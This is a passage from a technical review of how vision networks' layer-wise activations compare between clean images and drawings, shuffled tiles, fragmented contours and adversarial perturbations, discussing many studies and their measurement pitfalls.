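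The brain and VGG-16 tests differed too much to show that brains have a shared format for photos and drawings and VGG-16 doesn't. The brain classifiers distinguished pairs of individual objects, such as one animal from one tool, and did not have to find a general boundary between manmade and natural things. They also used repeated, noisy recordings for each picture from more than 20 people. A closer test for a network would check whether a drawing's activations are nearer to those of the matching photo than to those of other objects' photos.

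### Less texture, or a new set of later layers

Networks trained on ImageNet tend to rely on local texture more than people do, a tendency called texture bias. People rely mostly on shape. Texture bias would explain why these networks struggle with line drawings, which keep an object's shape but remove its texture. Singer and colleagues tested this explanation with a VGG-16 trained on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which style transfer has made texture a poorer guide to an object's class than shape.

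They also fine-tuned the original network on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of about 51,000 drawings covering the same 1,000 classes. They froze all the layers up to the fourth pooling layer and trained only the last three convolutional layers and the fully connected layers. The table compares the fine-tuned network's accuracies with those of the original network and of people.

| | Photos | Drawings | Sketches |
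|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 96% | 90% |
| VGG-16 trained on photos | 79% | 14% | 2% |
| VGG-16 trained on stylised photos | 79% | 50% | 14% |
| VGG-16 with later layers fine-tuned on drawings | 86% | 79% | 21% |

Training on stylised photos raised the number of correctly labelled drawings from 6 to 21, closing just over half the gap to the 33 photos the network labelled correctly. The photo-to-drawing RSA score also rose from the fourth pooling layer onwards, but not in earlier layers. Texture bias therefore explains much, but not all, of the failure. This experiment can't show which layers caused the failure, because the training changed weights throughout the network. The early filters could have become more useful for drawings without raising the RSA score.

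The fine-tuning result better shows how deep in the network the failure occurs. With the first ten convolutional layers frozen, accuracy on drawings rose to 79%, so those layers must already have passed on enough information to identify most of the drawn objects. Photo accuracy didn't fall, even though the fine-tuning used only drawings. By contrast, the VGG-16 that Vasiljevic and colleagues trained only on strongly blurred images lost most of its accuracy on sharp ones. One set of later layers can evidently classify both photos and drawings from the same frozen features, which supports a shared basis more strongly than the RSA curve does.

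It's less clear what was wrong with the original later layers. Singer and colleagues retrained about 94% of VGG-16's weights, and the retrained layers could have learned new ways of detecting objects in drawings instead of correcting how they combined the old features. They also tried only one split between frozen and retrained layers, which they chose because the RSA score peaked there. Retraining only the fully connected layers might have worked nearly as well, or starting the retraining one block earlier might have worked better.

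The results for sketches show that the shape of an RSA curve is not enough to diagnose a failure. The curve for sketches also rose to the fourth pooling layer and then fell, but fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 2% to 21%, a gain that was not statistically significant. Singer and colleagues suggest that ImageNet-Sketch may contain too few rough sketches, since most of its drawings are highly detailed. Alternatively, recognising rough sketches may require processing of global shape that such networks lack. The first explanation would leave open whether the frozen features are good enough. The second would mean that the network lacks something the later layers can't recover by recombining existing features.

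### Larger networks and simpler drawings

In *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues (2026) tested newer networks on matching pictures of the same object across styles. They used 24 items, including faces, animals, plants and places, each shown as a colour photo, an edge drawing and a geometric drawing. The geometric drawings were made of at most ten lines, ellipses, triangles and rectangles, so a fish could be an ellipse and a triangle.

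For each photo, the researchers ranked the 24 drawings by the distance between their activations and the photo's, and recorded the rank of the correct one. They repeated this between edge drawings and geometric drawings and averaged the ranks. A perfect network would have an average rank of 1, and guessing would give 12.5. The best result was 2.2, from a version of DINOv3, a vision transformer trained on about 1.7 billion images without class labels. Matching was weaker between photos and geometric drawings than between photos and edge drawings.

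Pajot and colleagues set the human rank at 1 because people recognise the drawings immediately, but they didn't measure it with the same matching task. The assumption is reasonable, since the images had passed a naming test that required over 90% accuracy from ten adults. Still, the gap between 2.2 and 1 isn't a measured difference between networks and people.

This test is stricter than RSA because the photo and the drawing of an object have to be near each other in the same layer. In three high-performing networks that Pajot and colleagues examined layer by layer, matching was best in the deeper layers. Across all the networks, the final layer matched best in 49% of cases. VGG-16's late separation of photos from drawings therefore does not occur in every deep network.

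It is harder to establish what the better networks have in common. Training method was the strongest predictor of average rank, with DINO first, training on image–caption pairs second and ordinary classification last. Networks trained on more images also tended to do better, while the number of weights made no significant difference. But the networks trained for classification had mostly learned from smaller datasets, so Pajot and colleagues couldn't fully separate the effect of training method from that of dataset size. Very large datasets are also more likely to include drawings, some perhaps very similar to the test images.

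Results from CLIP, a family of networks trained to match pictures with captions, suggest that training on drawings greatly helps a network recognise them. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimated that at least 7.9% of a web dataset used to train CLIP, about 16 million images, were drawings, paintings or other renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet. CLIP did markedly worse on renditions when it was trained on 57 million natural images alone. A newer network may therefore succeed on drawings because its training data included them, not because it learned from photographs to recognise objects in any style.

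Training on drawings in other styles can help too. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained CLIP networks on controlled mixtures of styles and tested them all on sketches of the same classes. A network trained almost entirely on natural images reached 19.5% accuracy. Adding clipart, paintings and other styles, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1%. Also including sketches of the tested classes raised it to 44.3%.

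Adding sketches of the wrong classes could slightly reduce accuracy. When Kempf and colleagues added sketches of some of the possible answers but not of the tested classes, accuracy was 28.1%, compared with 30.1% without any sketches. They suspected that the network had learned the shortcut of assigning any sketch to one of the classes it had seen as sketches. Replacing these sketches with ones of classes that weren't possible answers raised accuracy to 36.9%, which supports this explanation. The network can evidently use a picture's style to help classify it. Something similar might happen in VGG-16's late layers, where drawings of quite different objects cluster together, although Singer and colleagues didn't test this.

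Kempf and colleagues also found that successful generalisation requires photos and drawings to share representations in the intermediate layers. Even the networks trained on many styles failed on Quickdraw, a set of very simple doodles, and the researchers attribute this partly to a lack of shared intermediate features. Together with the results for VGG-16, this suggests that similarity in the middle layers is necessary but not sufficient for recognising drawings.

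The texture explanation may not fully apply to newer networks. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) compared VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, with three transformers, including CLIP and DINOv2. For simple textures, the transformers' activations predicted one another well but were only weakly related to VGG-19's. A transformer that fails on a drawing could therefore fail for a different reason, even if its similarity curve looks like VGG-16's.

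## What happens when the parts of an image are kept but rearranged or broken up?

Cutting a photograph into square tiles and shuffling them keeps the edges and textures within each tile but changes their positions. This is roughly the opposite of a line drawing, which changes an object's surface but keeps its parts in place. If a network detects the features in a shuffled image but combines them wrongly, its activations should match those for the original photograph in the early layers and differ in the late ones. The comparison is harder than for blur or noise because shuffling moves the features.

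### Moved features can look like lost features

Suppose a layer has two channels and four positions in a row. On the clean image, channel 1 outputs [5, 0, 0, 0] and channel 2 outputs [0, 2, 0, 0]. Reversing the positions gives [0, 0, 0, 5] and [0, 0, 2, 0]. The position-by-position cosine similarity is 0, as if the layer had lost both features. But the channel totals are (5, 2) in both cases, so their cosine similarity is 1.

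Neither score is a good guide to the next layer's output. Suppose a unit in that layer adds channel 1 at one position to channel 2 at the position to its right, subtracts 6 and applies a ReLU. It outputs 1 on the clean image, but after the reversal it outputs 0 at every position.

One remedy is to undo the shuffle on the layer's grid of activations, by moving each tile's block of activations back to where it came from before computing the cosine. This works only for units whose receptive field lies inside a single tile. If a 224-pixel image is cut into a 4 × 4 grid, each tile is 56 pixels wide, and few such units remain in VGG-16 after the second pooling layer:

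| After pooling layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptive field, in pixels | 6 | 16 | 44 | 100 | 212 |
| Positions with a field inside one tile | 86% | 51% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

From the third pooling layer on, almost every unit takes in pixels from neighbouring tiles, and the shuffle has changed which tiles those are. Similarity can therefore fall with depth even in a network with random weights, so comparison with an untrained network is essential. The fall should be more gradual than the table implies, since pixels near the edge of a receptive field have little influence. After the fourth pooling layer, a tile is 3.5 positions wide, so its activations can't be moved back exactly to their original positions.

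The other remedy is to pool over positions, for example by averaging each channel. This solves the alignment problem at every depth but discards the arrangement, which the shuffle was meant to test.

Neither remedy removes the new edges at the tile borders. Brightness usually jumps where two unrelated tiles meet, and an edge filter responds to that jump as it would to the outline of an object. A 4 × 4 shuffle creates six seams, each running the full width or height of the image. The cuts also split some parts, so an ear that crosses a border ends up in two places. A low similarity score in an early layer may come from these side effects.

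### Scrambling features inside the network

Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, avoided the seams by shuffling activations instead of pixels. They trained a base network whose final features each covered only a small square of the image, then froze it and trained a follow-up network on its output. They could shuffle the positions of the features before passing them to the follow-up network. Because the base network always received an intact image, the shuffle created no false edges and cut no parts in half.

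The squares ranged from 11 to 227 pixels wide. The researchers used three datasets: hand-drawn sketches in 125 classes, animal photographs in 50 classes, and ImageNet.

When the features were in their correct places, the follow-up network improved accuracy greatly on sketches when the squares were small, but only a little on the photographs. A follow-up network that couldn't combine features from different positions gained little on any dataset, so extra depth doesn't explain the improvement. Training the follow-up network on features in one fixed, scrambled order shrank the gain for sketches and eliminated it for photographs.

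Follow-up networks were also trained on features in the correct order and tested on scrambled ones. Their accuracy fell sharply on sketches but much less on animal photographs. Shuffling only neighbouring positions reduced accuracy far less, which suggests that the drop came from breaking up the larger arrangement.

The effect also varied widely between ImageNet classes. For each class that the network had recognised reliably, Farahat and colleagues calculated the F1 score, which combines missed images and false alarms, and divided the score after scrambling by the score before. With 11-pixel squares, the ratio ranged from 0.05 to 0.91. Classes with a distinctive texture, such as zebra and brain coral, were among the least affected, and water tower and horse cart were among the most. A similarity curve averaged over all of ImageNet would hide this difference, so it makes sense to plot classes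 separately.

Scrambling did less harm when the base network's squares were larger. Each feature could then represent a whole part, so the follow-up network had less to put together. A network that tolerates scrambling at a late layer may therefore have used the arrangement in earlier layers. Making the squares wider than 47 pixels, at which size each covers about 4% of the image's area, brought little further benefit, even on sketches. This suggests the networks relied more on the arrangement within medium-sized parts than on the shape of the whole object.

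The scrambling results are accuracies. Farahat and colleagues also used RSA to compare activations, but between networks with different receptive fields rather than between intact and scrambled features. Their design would suit the latter comparison well because the intact and scrambled features differ only in order, so any other difference must arise in the follow-up network.

### Networks that tolerate rearrangement

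*Extreme image transformations affect humans and machines differently* (Malik, Crowder and Mingolla, 2023) tested 32 people and three convolutional networks on seven ways of rearranging an image. The images were 320-by-320-pixel photographs from Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten unrelated classes. One network, VOneResNet50, places a bank of edge filters modelled on the primary visual cortex in front of a ResNet50. The table gives its accuracies and those of a plain ResNet50.

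| Change to the image | ResNet50 | VOneResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 72.2% |
| 160-pixel tiles shuffled | 85.6% | 75.1% |
| 20-pixel tiles shuffled | 85.0% | 49.5% |
| Pixels shuffled within 20-pixel tiles | 79.1% | 69.5% |
| Pixels shuffled within 160-pixel tiles | 53.9% | 40.6% |
| All pixels shuffled | 47.5% | 31.6% |

ResNet50's accuracy fell by about one percentage point when each image was cut into 256 tiles and the tiles were shuffled. People recognised every image when the tiles were at least 80 pixels wide, but did worse with smaller ones. When all the pixels were shuffled, people could only guess, whereas ResNet50 still got almost half the answers right, presumably by using the mix of colours.

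However, Malik and colleagues trained a separate copy of each network on each kind of rearrangement. The 85.0% result therefore shows that a network can learn to distinguish these ten classes without the arrangement of the tiles, but not that a network trained on intact photographs ignores arrangement. Not all networks tolerate rearranged tiles well. Shuffling small tiles harmed VOneResNet50 much more than shuffling the pixels inside them, and the false edges at the seams may be part of the reason. These comparisons between people and networks use answers and confidence ratings, so they can't show at which layer the networks differ.

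In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested a VGG-19 network trained only on ordinary photographs. They started with six black silhouettes that it classified correctly: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. They made one version by rearranging the parts while keeping most of the local outline, and another by adding a sawtooth edge while keeping the overall shape.

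| | Parts rearranged | Sawtooth edge |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, correct label in its top five | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| People, after one second | 28% | 92% |

VGG-19 recognized every rearranged object except the shirt, for which it gave "sweatshirt" as one of its five answers. On the sawtooth shapes, it ranked the correct label 96th on average. Baker and colleagues conclude that such networks use local pieces of outline but have no access to global shape.

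The contrast is striking, but six silhouettes are too few to support such a general claim. A sawtooth edge also adds many sharp corners that are rare in photographs of these objects, so VGG-19 could have failed because of the corners even if it uses global shape. The study recorded only output probabilities, which can't distinguish these two explanations. Comparing early-layer activations would help, because the corners should already change them.

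A distortion is supposed to leave the correct answer the same, but rearranging an object's parts may change it. People could rarely name the rearranged objects, and they pointed out that these weren't real versions of the objects. A network that stopped answering "hammer" for a scrambled hammer would arguably not be making an error.

*MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to run similar tests on far more images. Its datasets cover 30 findings from the psychology of vision and include silhouettes and line drawings with the top part mirrored. The toolbox can also compute the cosine similarity or Euclidean distance between two images' activations at many layers. One test used 15 networks to compare objects whose parts had changed their relation to each other with objects whose parts had only changed position. People notice changes in relation much more easily, but the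 networks' activations didn't show this difference. The main results use only the layer with the largest effect in each network, and Biscione and colleagues note that the pattern often varied considerably between layers.

### High similarity when arrangement was never used

A network can keep its late activations similar on a shuffled image because it never used the arrangement in the first place. BagNet is a convolutional classifier built to work this way. It is a version of ResNet-50 with most of its three-by-three filters replaced by one-by-one filters, so that in BagNet-33 no final feature covers more than 33 by 33 pixels. Each of the $N$ positions $p$ gives a score $s_c(p)$ for class $c$, and the network averages them:

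$$z_c = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{p=1}^{N} s_c(p)$$

Reordering the positions doesn't change the average, so BagNet's class scores would stay exactly the same if a shuffle moved every 33-pixel patch intact. With real tiles, the scores change somewhat because some patches cross the seams. A similarity curve based on pooled activations would stay high to the last layer, and the answer would usually be right. BagNet doesn't combine distant parts at all, so these results wouldn't show that it had combined the parts correctly despite the shuffle.

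A correct answer on intact images can be just as misleading, as Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) found in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*. Each of their images contained an outline made of three to nine straight lines, along with short, open lines as distractors. The task was to tell whether the outline was closed or had a gap, which seems to require following it all the way round. People scored 88.4%, and a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on these images scored 99.95%.

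BagNet-33 reached nearly 90% accuracy although it can't follow an outline across the image. Funke and colleagues mapped the evidence from each patch and found that BagNet could use a clue visible within a single patch, a short line with a loose end. Such a line usually belonged to an open outline, because the lines in the distractors were too long to fit inside a patch.

BagNet's success shows that the clue exists, but ResNet-50 may not have used it. The researchers therefore tested both networks on new versions of the images. When the distractors also had short lines, which hid the clue, BagNet failed but ResNet-50 still did well, so ResNet-50 evidently didn't depend heavily on loose ends. It hadn't learned a general idea of closure either, since its accuracy fell almost to chance when the lines changed colour or thickness.

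### The same tiles, two objects

Pairs of images that contain the same tiles but show different objects can test whether a network uses the arrangement of parts. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, made such pairs with an image generator. At every step, the generator adjusted 16 tiles to look like one object, such as a wolf, in one order and another object, such as an elephant, in a second order.

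A network scores a point only if it classifies both images in a pair correctly. With nine classes, random guessing would succeed about 1.2% of the time. A network that only added up evidence from within the tiles would give both images the same label and score zero. BagNet performed near chance, so the patches that cross the seams don't reveal the correct class.

Anagram scores varied widely across the 86 networks, even among those about equally accurate on ordinary photographs. A transformer trained on labelled photographs scored 23.6% on the anagrams and 76.4% on ImageNet, while SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained to match images with captions, scored 77.8% and 75.0%. Training methods that reduce texture bias barely raised the anagram score, so relying less on texture evidently doesn't make a network use the arrangement of parts.

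The best networks in this test approached human scores, so VGG-19's tolerance of scrambled silhouettes doesn't mean that newer networks ignore arrangement.

Anagrams would also be a useful control for a similarity curve. In a network that uses arrangement, late activations for the wolf and elephant anagrams should differ, even after pooling. If they are as similar as those for a clean photograph and its shuffled copy, high similarity on the shuffled photograph isn't evidence of robustness. If the anagrams' activations differ but those for the shuffled photograph still resemble the original's, the network can use arrangement but probably didn't need it for that photograph.

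Doshi and colleagues recorded activations at different depths. In a vision transformer, image patches exchange information through a step called attention, and a separate vector, the class token, gathers information for the decision. The researchers restricted attention at one stage of the network at a time, allowing each patch to draw either only on patches within one or two steps of it or only on patches further away. They then measured the cosine similarity between the altered class token and the original.

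In DINOv2, which scored 61.1% on the anagrams, letting patches exchange information only with nearby patches changed the class token substantially and lowered the anagram score, with the largest effects in the middle layers. Letting them exchange information only with distant patches changed little. The nearby-only restriction was less disruptive in the transformer that scored 23.6%. Doshi and colleagues conclude that DINOv2 recognises the anagrams through long-range exchange in the middle layers.

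However, the two restrictions remove very different amounts of information. DINOv2 divides the image into 256 patches, and at most 13 lie within two steps of any given patch, counting the patch itself. Allowing attention only to nearby patches therefore blocks about 95% of the patches, while preventing attention to nearby patches blocks about 5%. A fairer control would allow attention to only 13 distant patches. The difference between the two transformers is better evidence, because both had nearly the same restrictions.

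### Contours broken into fragments

Fragmenting an outline leaves gaps in it but keeps the remaining pieces in place. The clean and fragmented images still line up, so a layer-by-layer similarity curve can be computed without first un-shuffling the activations. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) tested 50 people and 1,038 networks on such images of everyday objects from 12 categories. They replaced each object's outline with dots or short line segments, and varied the number of fragments from 12% to 100% of the maximum that fitted without overlapping.

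Lonnqvist and colleagues translated the labels of networks that already output ImageNet labels into the 12 categories. They also trained a new linear readout on the activations of each network's second-to-last layer, using 120 other fragmented images for each condition. The following accuracies come from the trend lines they fitted to the results for people and for existing pretrained networks. Guessing among the 12 categories would give an accuracy of 8.3%.

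| Fragments shown | People | Networks' own answers | With a new readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 7% | 25% |
| 35% | 52% | 11% | 35% |
| 100% | 83% | 15% | 44% |

The new readout roughly tripled accuracy on the fullest outlines, so the second-to-last layer contained information that the original readout didn't use. This part of the failure fits the idea that features survive but the final decision uses them badly. The remaining gap may be because the information had already been lost by that layer, or because 120 images were too few to train a good readout. Because the test used only one layer, it can't show whether an earlier layer represented the objects better.

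Networks trained on more images did much better, with a correlation of 0.81 between training-set size and accuracy. GPT-4o, a large model that handles text and images, came close to human accuracy without a new readout. As with the anagrams, the failure is common but not inevitable.

People recognised objects more easily from line segments than from dots, and so did the networks. Networks with a larger advantage for segments were more accurate overall. Lonnqvist and colleagues interpret this advantage as evidence that a network joins fragments into a contour. But a segment also shows the local direction of the outline, which a dot doesn't, so a network could benefit from segments without joining them. Testing BagNet on the same images would help distinguish these explanations, because any advantage it showed for widely spaced segments would have to come from local direction alone.

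## At which layer do adversarial images part from clean ones?

An adversarial image has nearly the same pixels as the clean one. Many researchers limit the change to 8/255, so no pixel value moves by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. For a picture of medium brightness, the cosine similarity between the pixels of the two versions is then at least about 0.998. Blur, redrawing and shuffling change the pixels far more, and those changes may account for much of the difference in later layers. If adversarial images differ greatly from clean ones in a late layer, the difference must have grown inside the network, a process Liao and colleagues called error amplification.

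Such small changes also almost guarantee high similarity in the first layers. A successful attack always changes the output, because the attacker computed the perturbation to do that. The useful information in the curve is therefore how similarity falls between the first layers and the output.

### Pandas mistaken for monkeys

*Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* reports a "diverging point" between clean and adversarial images in ResNet101, a convolutional network whose accuracy on 1,000 images fell from 96.3% to 0.9% under attack. An expert compared 11 clean photographs of pandas with adversarial copies that the network labelled as guenon monkeys. After the diverging point, the mean cosine similarity between their activations kept falling until it reached 0.

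The expert then looked for the channel whose activation had dropped most at the diverging point. This channel responded to black patches that look like a panda's ear and was active on the clean images but not on the adversarial ones. In a later layer, a channel for panda faces also failed to respond, which the expert attributed to the missing ear. A channel for guenon faces was strongly active in the top right corner of one adversarial image, where a dark strip lay between two bright ones, as on a guenon's face.

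This only partly fits the idea that a network detects the features but combines them wrongly. The early layers barely changed, but the network had stopped detecting one feature, an ear. A later, extended study by the same group, also called *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, searched further back and traced the missing ear to a channel in an earlier layer that had failed to detect the ear's outline, so the error appeared to start earlier than the first study had suggested.

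### Selected channels, not whole layers

The similarity scores for the pandas cover only "critical neurons", the units that matter most for the network's answer. The researchers doubted that the size of a unit's activation was a good guide to its importance. In a photograph of a sheepdog with a ball, the most active unit they found responded to the ball, which has little to do with recognising the dog.

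They therefore looked for a small set of units $N_s$, out of all the units $N$, that could reproduce the network's prediction $p(x)$ by itself:

$$N^{opt} = \underset{N_s \subseteq N}{\arg\min}\; \big(p(x) - p(x; N_s)\big)^2 + \lambda |N_s|^2$$

The first term penalises a change in the prediction, and the second penalises a large set. Searching every possible set would take too long, so the researchers selected whole channels, one layer at a time, and estimated each channel's contribution by multiplying its activations by the gradient of the prediction. The gradient measures how much the prediction would change if an activation changed slightly. A unit with an activation of 10 and a gradient of 0 has an estimated contribution of 0, while one with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.3 has an estimated contribution of 0.6.

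This selection can make the fall in similarity look much larger than it is across the whole layer. Suppose 95 channels have an activation of 1 on both images, and the attack changes five panda channels from 1 to 0 and five monkey channels from 0 to 1. The cosine similarity is 0.95 over the whole layer but 0 over the ten channels that changed.

In the extended study, the researchers also found that the set of critical channels isn't unique. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, they found two almost equally good sets for one picture of a deer, each with a different channel for the deer's head. If the method selects one of these channels for the clean image and the other for its adversarial copy, the two sets look different even though both contain a detector for the head. The researchers concluded that their original method could overestimate the difference, so they changed it to favour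 channels the images share.

The ear explanation is plausible, but it also rests on one expert's interpretation of a few images. Comparing activations can't show whether restoring the ear channel would restore the label "panda". Activation patching could test that.

### Intermediate layers that keep the original class

*Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer* (2024) reports that the intermediate layers of an attacked ResNet152 stay "largely faithful to the original class". Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) describe this kind of experiment in more detail in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. They fine-tuned a ResNet152 on CIFAR-10, froze it, and trained a linear probe on each layer's activations to predict the image's class. Then they attacked the full network with 128 perturbations of at most 8/255 and checked whether the probes could still identify the original class.

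The attack only slightly lowered the probes' accuracy in most layers. The probability of the attacker's chosen class rose only in the very last layers, so "final layer" in the title is a little too narrow. When the network labelled an image of a dog "car", a probe could still identify it as "dog" from the activations through most of the network.

Intermediate layers are still vulnerable to direct attack. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan aimed a perturbation at one layer's probe, that probe's accuracy fell to 0. Attacks on early, middle or late layers mainly affected probes in the same part of the network. If an attack on a middle layer's probe leaves the later probes correct, information about the class must have got past the middle layer. A probe's wrong answer therefore doesn't show that its layer has lost that information.

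### Overlap on a two-dimensional map

In *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE*, Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2024) conclude that differences between adversarial and clean images emerge early, in the feature extraction layers. They tested two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10: WRN-28-10, designed by people, and DENSER, produced by an evolutionary search. For each layer, they used t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional vectors to two dimensions and tries to keep close neighbours together.

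A clean image and its adversarial copy count as overlapping if the copy is closer to the clean image than any clean image of another class is. The score, which is the share of pairs that overlap, was close to 1 in the first layers of both networks. In WRN-28-10, it was almost 0 after nine of the twelve residual blocks (groups of layers whose input is added to their output) when the limit was 8/255. When the limit was on the total squared change instead, the score fell that low one block later.

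DENSER's curve was less regular. Under the 8/255 limit, the overlap dropped significantly at one early convolutional layer, returned to nearly 1, and later fell to 0. Using the early drop to locate the divergence would have placed it too early in the network.

The score can be 1 even when the activations have changed a lot. Because t-SNE mainly preserves which vectors are neighbours, a copy can move far from its original and still overlap with it if no other image is nearer. The score can then fall suddenly when the copy gets new neighbours, even if the activations changed gradually.

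### How much do the studies disagree?

Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues measured CKA between clean and adversarial images at every layer (*Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, 2022). In ordinarily trained networks, CKA fell to near 0 by the final layer. On two subsets of ImageNet, it stayed high for up to the first third of the layers.

*Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks* (Renkhoff, Tan and colleagues, 2022) tested VGG-16 on 93 adversarial images and on copies with Gaussian noise of matching statistics. It compared heatmaps that show which parts of an image most influence the answer at each layer. The heatmaps generally changed more at deeper layers, and at most layers adversarial perturbations changed them more than the matched noise did. But the heatmaps depend on gradients that pass back through the later layers, so a heatmap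 can change at a layer whose activations haven't changed.

| Study | Network | What it compares | Where the two versions part |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* | ResNet101 | Cosine over critical channels | At a diverging point after the early layers |
| Fort and Lakshminarayanan | ResNet152 | Class read by linear probes | In the very last layers |
| Valentim and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | Overlap on a t-SNE map | Mostly in the last third of the blocks |
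| Cianfarani and colleagues | WRN-28-10 and ResNet-50 | CKA over whole layers | After up to a third of the layers, reaching near 0 at the end |
| Renkhoff and colleagues | VGG-16 | Cosine between heatmaps | Most strongly at the start of the fourth and fifth blocks |

Part of the disagreement is over what "feature extraction" means. Valentim and colleagues count all the convolutional layers as feature extraction, and almost all of WRN-28-10 is convolutional. By this definition, a fall after nine of twelve blocks happens during feature extraction, even though it is late in the network.

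Both networks reduce the size of their activation grids in stages, but they also divide their blocks among those stages differently. The last stage has four of the twelve blocks in WRN-28-10 and only three of the fifty in ResNet152. "The last third" of one network and "the very last layers" of the other may therefore refer to the same stage. Both results come from CIFAR-10 with the same limit on pixel changes, so the dataset can't explain the difference between them.

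The choice of measure probably explains much of the rest. A probe can stay accurate while the activations change greatly in directions it doesn't use, as a linear classifier did when Davari and colleagues shifted the activations for one class of images. Probes on CIFAR-10 also have to distinguish only ten classes, so they may stay accurate after a change that would cause a panda to be mistaken for a guenon among 1,000 classes.

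At the end of a network, images cluster by predicted class. If an attack made the network classify every cat as a dog and every dog as a cat, the same images would still be grouped together, and CKA could stay high. Its fall to near 0 suggests that the attack splits up the original classes. The t-SNE maps support this, because they show adversarial images in clusters of mixed true classes.

Once we allow for these differences, the studies are mostly compatible. The activations begin to change before the class becomes unreadable, and they change most late in the network. It's less clear whether the change is sudden or gradual, because the critical-channel and t-SNE scores can both make a fall look more sudden than it is. Applying cosine similarity, CKA and probes to the same images in the same network would test this.

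### Evidence that early layers matter

Siddiqui and Breuel's *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) seems to contradict the view that adversarial images diverge from clean ones in the late layers. The researchers divided VGG and ResNet classifiers into six modules, froze some, and retrained the rest on adversarial images with the correct labels. On CIFAR-10, retraining the early modules made the networks much more robust, while retraining only the late ones didn't. In ResNet-18, the gains levelled off after the first seven layers. On ImageNet, the middle modules mattered too.

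They also did the reverse, retraining parts of robust networks on ordinary images. Retraining just the first two modules on CIFAR-10 removed the robustness but hardly changed accuracy on clean images. Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow, in *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, likewise find that all layers of a robust network contribute to its robustness, but earlier ones more.

These experiments measure which layers must change for a network to withstand new attacks. Those may not be the layers where the activations diverge under an existing attack. Retraining VGG-16's later layers repaired most of its failure on line drawings because the drawings stayed the same. An attacker, however, can compute a new perturbation for the retrained network, and the frozen early layers still pass small pixel changes on to the later ones. The probe experiments fit this explanation, since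 Fort and Lakshminarayanan could fool even an early layer's probe by attacking it directly.

Two findings still conflict directly: Siddiqui and Breuel found that clean and adversarial activations had substantially different distributions after the first block of a ResNet-50, whereas Valentim and colleagues found almost complete overlap in early layers. Siddiqui and Breuel mapped activations at single positions, including some in the background. In flat background, even a faint perturbation can be large relative to the original signal. The same change may be too small to separate an adversarial image from its original when averaged over the whole image.

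### After adversarial training

Adversarial training, or training a network on attacked images with their correct labels, keeps the activations for clean and adversarial images similar until much deeper in the network. In the robust networks that Cianfarani and colleagues trained, CKA between the two sets of activations stayed high until roughly the last ten layers.

A robust WRN-28-10's activations for clean and attacked images looked almost the same under CKA through most of its depth, but its accuracy fell from 87.6% on clean test images to 44.2% on attacked ones. The ordinary version's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 0%. CKA pools the images whose classification changed under attack with those whose classification didn't, so separate curves for the two groups would be more informative.

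Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023), in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, tested whether this depends on how a network learns. They trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with supervised learning, which uses labels; contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels to give similar activations to altered copies of the same image; and supervised contrastive learning, which also treats images with the same label as similar. With all three methods, clean and adversarial activations differed greatly in the layers near the end of the network after standard training, and were much more similar after adversarial training.

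The contrastive network trained without labels still had a dip in similarity in its middle layers and was less robust than the others. Further adversarial training of the whole network with labels reduced the dip and improved robustness. Stronger attacks during training also raised similarity in the later layers.

Ghofrani and colleagues conclude that making a network's activations for clean and adversarial images more similar improves robustness, especially near the end of the network. Similarity and robustness do rise together in their results, but the extra training changed both, so the results don't establish that one caused the other. A network whose activations barely depended on the image would also have similar activations for both versions, but it would classify images poorly.

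### Transformers

The evidence on transformers is thinner. Fort and Lakshminarayanan put a linear classifier on each layer of a ViT-B/16 and combined the classifiers' answers, limiting the influence of any one layer. The combined accuracy stayed above zero for perturbations of up to 5/255, whereas the last layer alone failed at around 3/255. This is compatible with intermediate layers keeping some information about the original class, but the evidence is indirect because the result also depends on how the answers are combined and how well the attack was suited to the combination.

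The forum post *Analysing adversarial attacks with linear probing* gives a more direct example. It gradually changes a picture of a lemon until a CLIP vision transformer labels it "tomato", and uses a probe on layer 11 to check for an oval shape. The probe stops detecting the shape during the attack. This looks more like the panda's missing ear than a wrong decision based on intact features, but it is only one image and one layer. Running the same probe on earlier layers would show where it first stops detecting the shape.

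## Does a fall in similarity show which layer causes the error?

The layer where similarity falls may not be the one that causes the error. The usual diagnosis places the error there by assuming that high similarity in the early layers means the features there are intact, and that low similarity in the late layers means those layers mishandle them. Both assumptions can fail, and an example with only two units can show how.

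Suppose a network answers "cat" when unit 2 is positive and "dog" when it is negative. On a clean picture of a cat, the activations are (10, 0.5).

| Distorted activations | Cosine | Relative distance | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, −0.5) | 0.995 | 0.10 | Changes to "dog" |
| (−10, 0.5) | −0.995 | 2.0 | Stays "cat" |

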